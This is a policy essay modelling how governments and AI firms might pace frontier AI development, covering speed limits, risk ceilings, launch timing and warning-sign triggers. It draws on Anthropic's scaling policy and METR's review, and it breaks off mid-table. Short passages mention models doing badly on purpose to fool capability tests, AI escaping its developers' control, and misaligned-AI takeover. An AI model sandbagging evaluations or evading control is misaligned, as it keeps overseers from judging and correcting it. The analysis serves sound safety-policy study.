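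Slowing a programme down increases the risk that builds up over time, but not the risk from each experiment. Suppose a leak has a hazard of 0.1 percent a month and each experiment adds 1 percent. Ten experiments at one a month give a total hazard of 0.01 + 0.10, or 0.11, which means a 10 percent chance of an accident. At one experiment every six months, the programme lasts 60 months, the total hazard is 0.16, and the chance rises to 15 percent. The slower programme is more dangerous because the laboratory did not use the extra time to reduce either risk. Halving both would have lowered the chance to 8 percent.

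### Adopting a technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a disaster will reveal the flaw at a random time, and some of the industries that have switched will be unable to switch back.

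In their example, the chance of a flaw starts at 20 percent, and the disaster would take 20 years to come on average. Each industry that has switched then has an even chance of being stuck with the new technology. The damage each year would be one to five times the industry's output, depending on the industry. As long as no disaster happens, people grow more confident that there is no flaw. After t quiet years, the chance of one is

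0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8).

An industry should switch once its yearly gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a flaw, times the 5 percent yearly hazard of the disaster, times the 50 percent chance of being stuck, times the present value of all later damage and lost output. The next table applies this rule to the example. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the last two columns show how many industries should have switched if the new one improves by 2.6 or 3.8 percent.

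| Quiet years | Chance of a flaw | Switched, at 2.6% growth | Switched, at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In this model, adoption should start slowly and then accelerate. After the first two decades, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay loses little by comparison. This effect of faster growth holds only when the damage in an industry is greater than its output. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

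Companies left to themselves would switch too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media platforms, which could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A government could tax each industry for the expected damage that its companies ignore. If it cannot tax each industry separately, it can still bar the most dangerous uses until the chance of a flaw is low.

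The schedule of 40 to 60 years depends heavily on how quickly a flaw would show itself. If the disaster came after two years on average instead of 20, the same rule would complete the switch to the slower-growing technology in about 12 years. The rule also assumes that everyone would notice the disaster. If people noticed only half of these disasters, the chance of a flaw after 40 quiet years would be 12 percent instead of 3, and a regulator following the table would be far too confident.

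People in this model learn only by waiting, since the disaster comes at the same time whether one industry has switched or all of them have. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) studied the opposite case, in which people learn about the harms by using the technology, and found that this generally favours faster adoption. A regulator therefore needs a rule that doesn't depend on knowing in advance which kind of learning matters more.

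### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* models a firm that decides in each period how far to raise the "level" of a technology, and can never lower it. The level may represent how far the technology has been developed or how widely it is sold. Higher levels bring society more benefit if the technology is good and more harm if it is bad. The firm knows everything the regulator knows and may know much more, but the regulator cannot tell what else the firm has learned or how fast it is learning. The firm is also more willing to gamble than society would be, because it keeps a large share of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

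The regulator can use any combination of taxes, subsidies and bans based on the level, the date and its own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the combination that gives society the best result in the worst case over what the firm might know and how much it might like to gamble. They prove that an adaptive speed limit achieves this. The regulator works out how fast it would raise the level if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and uses that plan to set a cap for each period. The firm may not exceed the cap and pays nothing if it stays within it. The regulator moves the cap when it learns something new.

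The first step of the proof is to show that no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own plan, because the firm might know nothing beyond what the regulator knows. The harder step is to show that the speed limit never does worse than that plan. A firm that always goes as fast as the limit allows carries out the regulator's plan, so the only remaining case is a firm that goes more slowly.

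Suppose that with one more step, society would gain 10 if the technology is good and lose 10 if it is bad, and the firm would get all of the gain but bear only half the harm. Society should want the step if the technology is more than 50 percent likely to be good, but the firm will want it if the chance is above 33 percent. A firm that refuses the step must therefore have learned something bad enough that society should refuse it too. A firm that thinks the chance is 40 percent will go ahead, at an expected loss to society of 2, unless the cap stops it. In reality, a firm may also hold back to wait for more news before deciding. Much of the proof is devoted to showing that society benefits from this caution too.

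A tax on development does not give the same protection as a fixed cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a firm that can learn about the danger only by developing the technology, when the harm would come as a rare disaster. Each step without a disaster makes the firm a little more optimistic. In the worst case, it is always just optimistic enough to take the next step, although society would have stopped long before. Under a simple tax, the expected result can therefore be bad without limit. A fixed cap prevents this and still lets the firm stop earlier if it gets bad news.

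Of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one that the regulator would choose again at every stage of development. A regulator could get the same worst-case result by adding a subsidy for firms that reach the cap. But once development was under way, it would want to cancel the subsidy, because without it firms would stop sooner after bad news. Firms that expected the cancellation would not take the original rule seriously. The proof that the speed limit is the only such rule assumes that the technology has a finite number of levels.

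The theorem's guarantee depends above all on the regulator being able to observe the level, because a cap can't restrain a firm that raises the level in secret. For a chemical, the level might be tonnes produced, but AI has no obvious measure. Regulators could cap the compute used in training, but as training methods improve, they would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the permitted ability constant. They could test the models' abilities instead, but the AI Futures Project points out that a company could make its models do badly on purpose, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

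The other assumptions also matter. If the firm can withdraw the technology, a speed limit may be too cautious. The guarantee covers one firm, so it leaves out rivals who speed up while that firm obeys. It also assumes that the regulator withholds no relevant information from the firm, which may be untrue of an intelligence agency. The theorem gives only the form of the rule, so to set the cap, the regulator still needs its own estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should decide this and how to monitor and enforce the limit.

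### Ceilings on risk

A government could instead limit the danger directly. The AI Futures Project proposes four ways to pace American frontier developers, and each requires the regulator to observe something different.

| Rule | The group's example | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | all compute serves customers | that no compute goes to improving models |
| Shares of compute | at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | what each company uses its compute for |
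| Older models for research | AI research may use only models at least nine months old | which models do the research |
| Risk ceiling | less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | the danger itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The group considers the risk ceiling the best of the four if it works well, because it slows companies only when that makes them safer. But it would need assessors who can estimate the danger accurately and resist pressure from the companies. One percent a month is also a very high risk by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that destroys an aircraft.

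Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and that development will not fall too far behind. In his example, developers working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that can do all of a company's programming to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. The regulator allows at most 12 months of delay, the time a rival might need to catch up, so the developers have 30 months in all. The ceiling is a hazard of 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

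Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means an average wait of about eleven days for a catastrophe. This hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times (2^5.8 is about 57).

In the example, developers normally spend 5 percent of their compute on safety research, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month and so takes about eight months to halve it. If they spent all their compute on safety, they would learn only 2.74 times as fast, because more compute brings diminishing returns. Each halving would then take 2.9 months. Before rounding, the minimum time is

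5.84 × 2.94 = 17.2 months.

This fits within the 30 months allowed, but only if safety research is about as productive as assumed in the example. If its productivity is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) of that level, no rule can satisfy both promises.

The developers must build the final model within the 30 months as well as finish the safety research. Gan tests a plan in which they spend the first year on safety research alone and then develop AI at the original pace. Their compute quadruples during that year, so development that would have taken half of their compute now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. Under this plan, the developers can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, nobody knows whether another plan would work.

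At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed under the original assumption about productivity. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They get no service for the first 30 months, which few companies could survive without outside money. If the regulator could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, a plan with seven and a half months of safety work would reduce customers' loss to 4.1 percent. At exactly the assumed productivity, that plan would also leave an 8 percent risk.

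The risk is low because of this particular plan, and the ceiling alone would allow much more. A hazard of 4.92 percent a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. To keep the total risk low, a government has to limit the total as well as the monthly rate.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The inputs to this calculation are judgements, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which stressed that it was highly uncertain. It also guessed that a good risk ceiling could reduce the 75 percent to around 40. Gan calculated the productivity of safety research by assuming that a one-year pause would produce exactly that reduction. The 8 percent therefore depends on two guesses about risk, and a regulator who doubts either has no reason to trust it.

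Other people put the danger much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the typical AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent for comparable outcomes. A lower starting risk would not change the 57 or 69 percent, because the example lowers the ceiling in proportion. The result depends more on whether lessons from early models still apply to later ones. If half of those lessons are lost as AI advances, the plan works only if safety research is more productive than the example assumes.

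The same question affects when to slow down. In the example, a one-month pause at the start adds knowledge that removes 8.6 percent of a future hazard of 1.386, or 0.119. The world is exposed to another 0.002 during the pause, so the net reduction is 0.117. By month 16, a pause at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and little of the later hazard remains to be prevented. The AI Futures Project would rather do most of the slowing down late in the process, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research. Gan finds that if safety research becomes three times as productive and early knowledge loses half its value, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the first day to about month nine.

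If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger. Using fixed shares of compute to stretch development from 18 to 30 months then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. With fixed shares, everyone at least knows when each advance will arrive, while under a risk ceiling the dates are uncertain. In Gan's main simulation, staying under the ceiling takes 25 months of delay if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

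Developers could also do more safety research without slowing down, by using compute that would otherwise serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Customers would receive 11.5 percent less service over the 18 months. The estimate rests on the same guesses, but it shows that developers have options besides moving fast with little safety research and moving slowly with a lot.

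### The case against delay

Delay causes deaths if the technology would have saved lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could end ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

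The 97 percent limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. The calculation also compares launching now only with never launching, but a government could also wait and launch more safely.

Bostrom goes on to consider waiting. Suppose each person has a yearly chance m of dying before the launch, and the risk of catastrophe p falls at a rate r as safety research advances. The chance of living to see a successful launch after t years is e^(−mt)(1 − p). Waiting a little longer lowers the first part by a proportion m a year and raises the second by rp/(1 − p). Ignoring the value of the years people live in the meantime, they should wait until the risk has fallen to

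p = m / (m + r).

If people have 40 years left on average, m is 2.5 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they should launch when it reaches 20 percent, after about nine years. If it falls by 50 percent a year, they should launch at 5 percent, after about five years. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, they should launch immediately. Bostrom likewise finds that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, and that the best launch date is earlier when safety progress is very fast or very slow. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, never launching is best in his model.

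He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the real system and can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy assumes that an unreleased system is reasonably safe to keep and study. But the danger in Gan's example is that AI escapes its developers' control, which can happen while only the company is using it.

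People who care about future generations will accept much longer delays, because a catastrophe would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and its online preface says that anyone who wants the best timing overall has to consider other factors. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His criticism applies more to the paper's advice to reach AGI capability quickly than to its advice to pause before full deployment. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder observes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. The head of an AI company may therefore prefer an earlier launch than the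 public does, even if they agree about the danger.

The usual political objection to slowing down is that rivals would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. If catching up took only six months, Gan's developers would have 24 months instead of 30, and safety research would have to be at least 72 percent as productive as assumed, up from 57 percent. If they could not delay at all, the minimum would be 96 percent. A secret programme could already be closer than the regulator thinks, and the regulator would then be promising a longer delay than the country's lead allows. But slowing the leader also slows rivals who copy its models or steal its methods.

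A slower pace also means less learning from use. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because development since then has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm so far. Even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage useful work. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after companies faced a possible extension of their legal liability.

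Experience from use is good evidence about harms that are common and quick to appear, such as wrong answers to medical questions. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, because people would usually go a long time without one even if the technology were dangerous. A limit on the speed of development still lets people learn from use about common, quick harms, because firms can release a technology in stages.

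Bostrom warns that a pause may also drive work underground or into the military, and that pausing too early may make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Chips and methods may keep improving during a pause, so developers rush ahead when it ends. In Gan's example, a year's pause at the start lowers the danger slightly even if nobody learns anything, because developers then pass through the most dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that a sudden jump is no more dangerous than the same progress in small steps. If it is more dangerous, the pause could increase the overall danger.

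These objections are strongest against a long pause while the danger is still low, and weaker against preparing to slow down later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while governments build the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order companies to slow down today with very little preparation, but that preparing first would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. That preparation includes measuring how much safety research reduces the danger, since Gan's regulator cannot promise any ceiling without at least a lower bound on that reduction.

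## Writing rules that take effect on a warning sign

A government that plans to slow a technology down later has to decide when to begin. If it leaves the decision until the danger looks close, officials will first have to agree on what the evidence means, while the companies involved argue for more time. With a trigger, officials choose in advance which observation will immediately put a prepared measure into effect.

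### The parts of a trigger

A town on a river might decide to evacuate whenever the water level at an upstream gauge reaches five metres. A named official reads the gauge, and the buses start running as soon as the water reaches that level. Rehearsals have shown that an evacuation takes eight hours. A flood takes twelve hours to travel from the gauge to the town, so the residents have four hours to spare.

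A fault in any part of the rule can make it useless. If the gauge were only six hours upstream, the flood would arrive two hours before the evacuation ended. If the rule required the mayor only to "consider" an evacuation, the argument over whether to evacuate would start when the water was already high. And if the owner of a riverside hotel read the gauge, residents would have reason to doubt the readings.

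There is no direct way to measure how dangerous an advanced AI is. Evaluators give models tasks whose answers can be marked, such as programming problems, and then have to judge what score corresponds to a dangerous ability.

### How far below the danger to place it

Suppose that an index of AI ability rises 14 points a year and that models become dangerous at a known level. If the response takes 18 months, the trigger has to be at least

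14 × 1.5 = 21 points

below that level. If progress then doubles to 28 points a year, AI covers the same 21 points in nine months, and the danger arrives when the response is only half finished.

| Pace of progress | Points a year | How long 21 points last | Gap needed for an 18-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| as before | 14 | 18 months | 21 points |
| 1.5 times | 21 | 12 months | 32 points |
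| 2 times | 28 | 9 months | 42 points |
| 3 times | 42 | 6 months | 63 points |

The pace may also rise gradually during the response. If it starts at 14 points a year and doubles every year, the index rises by 14(2^t − 1)/ln 2 points in t years. That is 37 points in 18 months, with the first 21 in just over a year.

Evaluators also need time to notice that a model has passed the trigger. If they test every six months, they may find out six months late, which adds 7 points to the gap at the original pace. Anthropic (2026) lengthened its own testing interval from three months to six in 2024, after it finished one round three days late and concluded that rushing made the tests worse. In the example, the extra three months add 3.5 points to the gap.

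Scores also contain errors. If the standard error is 3 points, a model exactly at the trigger will score below it half the time. To cut the chance of missing such a model to 5 percent, officials have to set the trigger about another 5 points lower (1.645 × 3). The full gap is then 33 points (21 + 7 + 5), more than two years of progress at the original pace. A trigger that far from the danger is safer, but it commits people to an expensive response while the danger is still hard to see.

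An early version of Anthropic's policy included a margin of this kind, a "6x scaling buffer" meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. Such a margin is easy to calculate only if the danger level is known. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that one set of tests had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions instead.

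### If-then commitments

AI companies have written triggers into their own safety policies. The February 2026 post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* describes them as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model passes a certain threshold of ability, for example in the biology needed for weapons, the company must have certain safeguards in place. It therefore doesn't have to pay for safeguards against abilities that no model yet has. State laws now require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, but the companies still choose their own thresholds.

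The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has four.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| AI can significantly help people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | keep its existing filters, access controls and security at least as strong |
| AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection |
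| People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results | report on what its models can do, how they behave and how it monitors them |
| AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | record and analyse all critical AI development, research stronger security, and test its models for dangerous tendencies |

Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026 it has separated the measures it plans to take alone from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. At the fourth threshold, for instance, it recommends that developers make a convincing case that even a malicious employee with full access could get little help towards causing a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations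 unilaterally, because if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

That is a serious argument, but it leaves the trigger with a weaker consequence. When Anthropic passes the fourth threshold, it has to do more monitoring, research and reporting. It may also pause development, but its policy does not require a pause.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

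The fourth threshold has had the hardest test so far. Anthropic currently applies it only to AI research and can meet it in two ways. It can have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can reach "dramatic acceleration", which requires the company to "observe or expect" that AI abilities will improve at twice the earlier rate. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

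Doubling here means two years of progress in one. If a normal year triples the computing power used in training and triples the efficiency of the methods, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold gain (2 × 9).

The threshold measures progress, not how productive researchers feel. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the computers, and the result may be worthless. METR (2026) had already found, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small. METR also thought the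 report overlooked a large acceleration that could come before full automation.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Its estimate that progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025 covers only well-specified tasks. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many tests, and the index's results depend on how analysts use it.

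| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| the same, allowing for errors in the models' scores | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| other assumptions about the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

With a threshold of 2, the choice of method decides whether the trigger fires. Brinsa notes that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Whoever writes such a trigger therefore has to specify both the number and the method, including which models count and which period they are compared with. Otherwise people can choose the method after seeing the result.

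On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its general pace of progress, not on observations of its current models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns only that model, while the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

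Including expectations helps because evaluators can confirm a change of pace only after it has lasted for some time. Suppose an index is 21 points below the danger level when its growth doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The difference between a score from that moment and a later one has a standard error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, an evaluator has to wait until the score has risen about 7 points (1.645 × 4.2) more than it would have at the old pace. The index takes six months to gain those extra points, and the evaluator then has only a 50 percent chance of detecting the change. By that time the index has risen 14 points and is three months from the danger level.

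### Who holds the evidence

Anthropic wrote this threshold, collected most of the measurements, decided which to publish, and declared the threshold met. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence on the grounds that it could help other AI developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

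The redactions mattered most near the threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report, which METR saw, gave an estimate just below 2 and said "it seems plausible we do exceed" that factor. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. Readers of the public report could not have known that the company was within two percent of its own trigger on that measure.

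Qualified people also disagreed about whether the threshold had already been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought in November that the threshold had been crossed. It also points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump.

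The declaration itself is no easier to check. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted its forecasts for future models. It chose the more alarming answer, so it was not hiding a breach. But another company with the same wording and evidence could have decided that it did not yet expect a doubling, and outsiders could not have proved it wrong.

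Even with access to all the evidence, Anthropic was late to detect a significant acceleration. While revising its prospectus, it first warned that it might recognise one only afterwards, and a week later added that this had already happened.

Publishing everything might speed up the AI race, but a regulator could see the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The company also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it, with access comparable to its own risk assessors'. This would be a large improvement, but the company could withdraw the access. A regulator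 with a legal right to the data could decide for itself whether the warning sign had appeared.

### Whether people respond to an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, argued in 2017 that AGI would have no "fire alarm", meaning an event that makes it socially acceptable to be alarmed. His main evidence was a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone responded. But five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Only 10 percent of students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded.

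If three students had each responded independently at the same rate as students who were alone, all three would have stayed put in about 1.6 percent (0.25³) of groups. The actual share was 63 percent. Yudkowsky argues that this happens because nobody wants to look frightened, so each person tries to seem calm and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm makes it easier to act because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no event before AGI to do the same for AI, and argued that people should act while still uncertain because those who waited for such an event would act too late.

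Katja Grace (2021), known for her surveys of AI researchers, agrees that embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but doubts that they need an alarm or that alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm also rang. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks societies more often respond as evidence builds, discussion spreads and a few people risk looking foolish by speaking early. She thinks each person can decide how much evidence is enough, and should allow for the general bias towards calm.

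The reaction to METR's assessment looks more like Grace's account. No single event settled the question, but many forecasters moved their dates, and Mowshowitz, who had moved his earlier, was surprised that so many others were surprised. But changing a forecast takes little effort, and Yudkowsky's argument is about actions that require sacrifice. Grace herself does not think the gradual process is obviously good enough.

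A trigger can help whichever of them is right. Grace suggests that an alarm can give people objective evidence to defend their caution, as a worried patient might point to a reading on a medical device. An official who orders companies to slow down because a score has passed a published level does not have to defend a personal fear. But the official needs authority to act on the score, or the alarm will start another debate.

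### Fixed dates and standing capacity

A government can also start its response on a fixed date. This is useful when the technology's arrival may go unseen, because a date requires no measurement and nobody can dispute whether it has come. The plans to replace vulnerable encryption use dates for this reason. But a fixed date doesn't adjust if the danger comes earlier or later than expected.

Anthropic uses deadlines as well as thresholds. In February 2026 it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October 2026. Its planned response to the AI research threshold includes a similar goal, so the deadline had put part of that response in place five weeks before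 Anthropic declared the threshold met. However, Anthropic describes such targets as public goals rather than firm commitments.

A duty that applies to every new model removes the need to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic found that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

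Governments could also build the ability to respond before any warning sign appears. Winter and Bullock argue that if governments begin only when the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". They assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within about ten years, though nobody knows when, and that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. They also assume that it will eventually need some governance, that nobody knows how best to govern it, and that competent institutions take a long time to build. Their proposals include secure channels for companies' reports, protection for whistleblowers, exchanges of information between allies, standards for protecting models from theft, and government teams that can test models before release.

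This kind of capacity lets a government respond faster. In the earlier example, a government that can respond in six months instead of 18 needs a gap of only 7 points. For that government, a gap of 21 points would be enough even if progress tripled.

Suppose officials start watching today for a danger with a constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year. Their trigger gives at least 18 months' warning in 60 percent of cases and at least six months' in 80 percent. If the danger arrives before a response started today could be completed, no rule can start the response early enough. The table shows the chance that the danger arrives before the response is complete.

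| When the response starts | Response takes 18 months | Response takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| now | 14% | 5% |
| in three years | 36% | 30% |
| when the trigger fires | 48% | 24% |
| when the trigger fires or in three years, whichever is first | 23% | 10% |

Starting now is always safest, so it is the right choice for a cheap measure. For an expensive one, such as slowing a whole industry, combining the trigger with a date roughly halves the chance of being late compared with the trigger alone, because the date covers some of the cases in which the trigger fails. The right-hand column applies only once the capacity exists, and building it may take years.

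Winter and Bullock argue that almost anything governments can do to improve their chances is worth its cost, and that their proposals would burden companies very little. The first claim does not help in choosing between proposals when money is limited, and the second is doubtful for compulsory testing, which could delay a release. Their case is stronger for the cheap measures, such as reporting channels, which would be useful under almost any later policy.

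### How triggers and capacity decay

Anthropic (2026) lists nine versions of its policy published since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes made the policy clearer. The February version described AI research that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which could have meant either faster progress or more productive researchers. The next version specified faster progress.

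But the baseline also changed. The current threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress seen without significant help from AI, so it can rise over time. If extra staff and computers had raised the index's growth in the example from 14 to 20 points a year, the threshold would have risen from 28 to 40. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

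A company can also keep the threshold but weaken the measures it triggers. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, and called the revision minor. Companies need to be able to correct mistakes in their policies, and Anthropic at least keeps a public record of its changes. One safeguard would be to let stricter rules take effect immediately but delay looser ones for longer than the response takes, so that a company close to a threshold could not avoid it by rewriting the rule. Winter and Bullock want regulators to be able to update definitions faster than a legislature can. Those regulators would need a similar safeguard, because they could also use that power to loosen a rule under pressure.

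False alarms also weaken a trigger, because after two or three of them officials may stop believing the next one. If evaluators test four times a year and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If a danger has a 10 percent chance of arising each year and the trigger catches 80 percent of dangers, it will produce an average of about 0.08 true alarms and 0.2 false ones a year, so only about 29 percent of alarms will be real. Responding to an alarm is still worthwhile if the response costs less than 29 percent of the damage it would prevent when the alarm is real.

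They could wait for a second positive test before acting. If the errors are independent, this cuts the chance of a false alarm from 5 percent to 0.25 percent for each pair of tests. It also delays action by three months, or 3.5 points at the original pace. Dividing the response is often better, with a small step after the first alarm and a larger one after confirmation. The American network that detected the first Soviet atomic test had already produced 111 alerts from natural causes. Its operators were still able to investigate the next one because the first step was only to send up more planes.

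Standing capacity usually shrinks less noticeably, through budget cuts. Winter and Bullock's plan puts most of the cost on taxpayers rather than companies, so the cost appears in the budget every year, while the benefit may never be visible. An office that loses 10 percent of its staff each year has 48 percent left after seven years. If its speed is proportional to its size, a response that once took six months will take more than 12, and a trigger timed for the original office will come too late.

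Quiet years can justify spending somewhat less on the office if officials were unsure of the hazard rate and would have noticed an arrival. Otherwise the office is at least as necessary as it was at the start.

An office is easier to defend if it has useful work between emergencies. Staff who test each new model and read companies' reports keep their skills up to date, and other parts of government come to depend on the results. The office should rehearse its response regularly and time it. If an exercise takes ten months instead of six, the government has to restore the staff or set the trigger to go off earlier.

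## Limiting the danger from a race between rivals who cannot see each other

A developer that slows down at a warning sign may lose its lead to a rival that does not. Anthropic gives this as a reason for not committing unilaterally to its strictest safeguards. The strength of this reason depends partly on how close the rival is, which developers usually have to guess. If they wrongly believe that a distant rival is close, they may cut safety work needlessly. But they may also cut it if they learn that a rival really is close.

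### How beliefs about a rival change the choice

In a simple example, two developers compete for the same technology. Winning without a disaster is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, while a disaster is worth −100 to each, whoever causes it. Full safety tests remove the danger but take time. If the winner skips them, the chance of a disaster is 20 percent, so winning without tests is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or 60, on average.

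One developer has to choose without knowing whether its rival is equally advanced or far behind. The table assumes that the rival runs its own tests.

| Rival's position | Chance of winning with tests | Chance without tests | Value of testing | Value of skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
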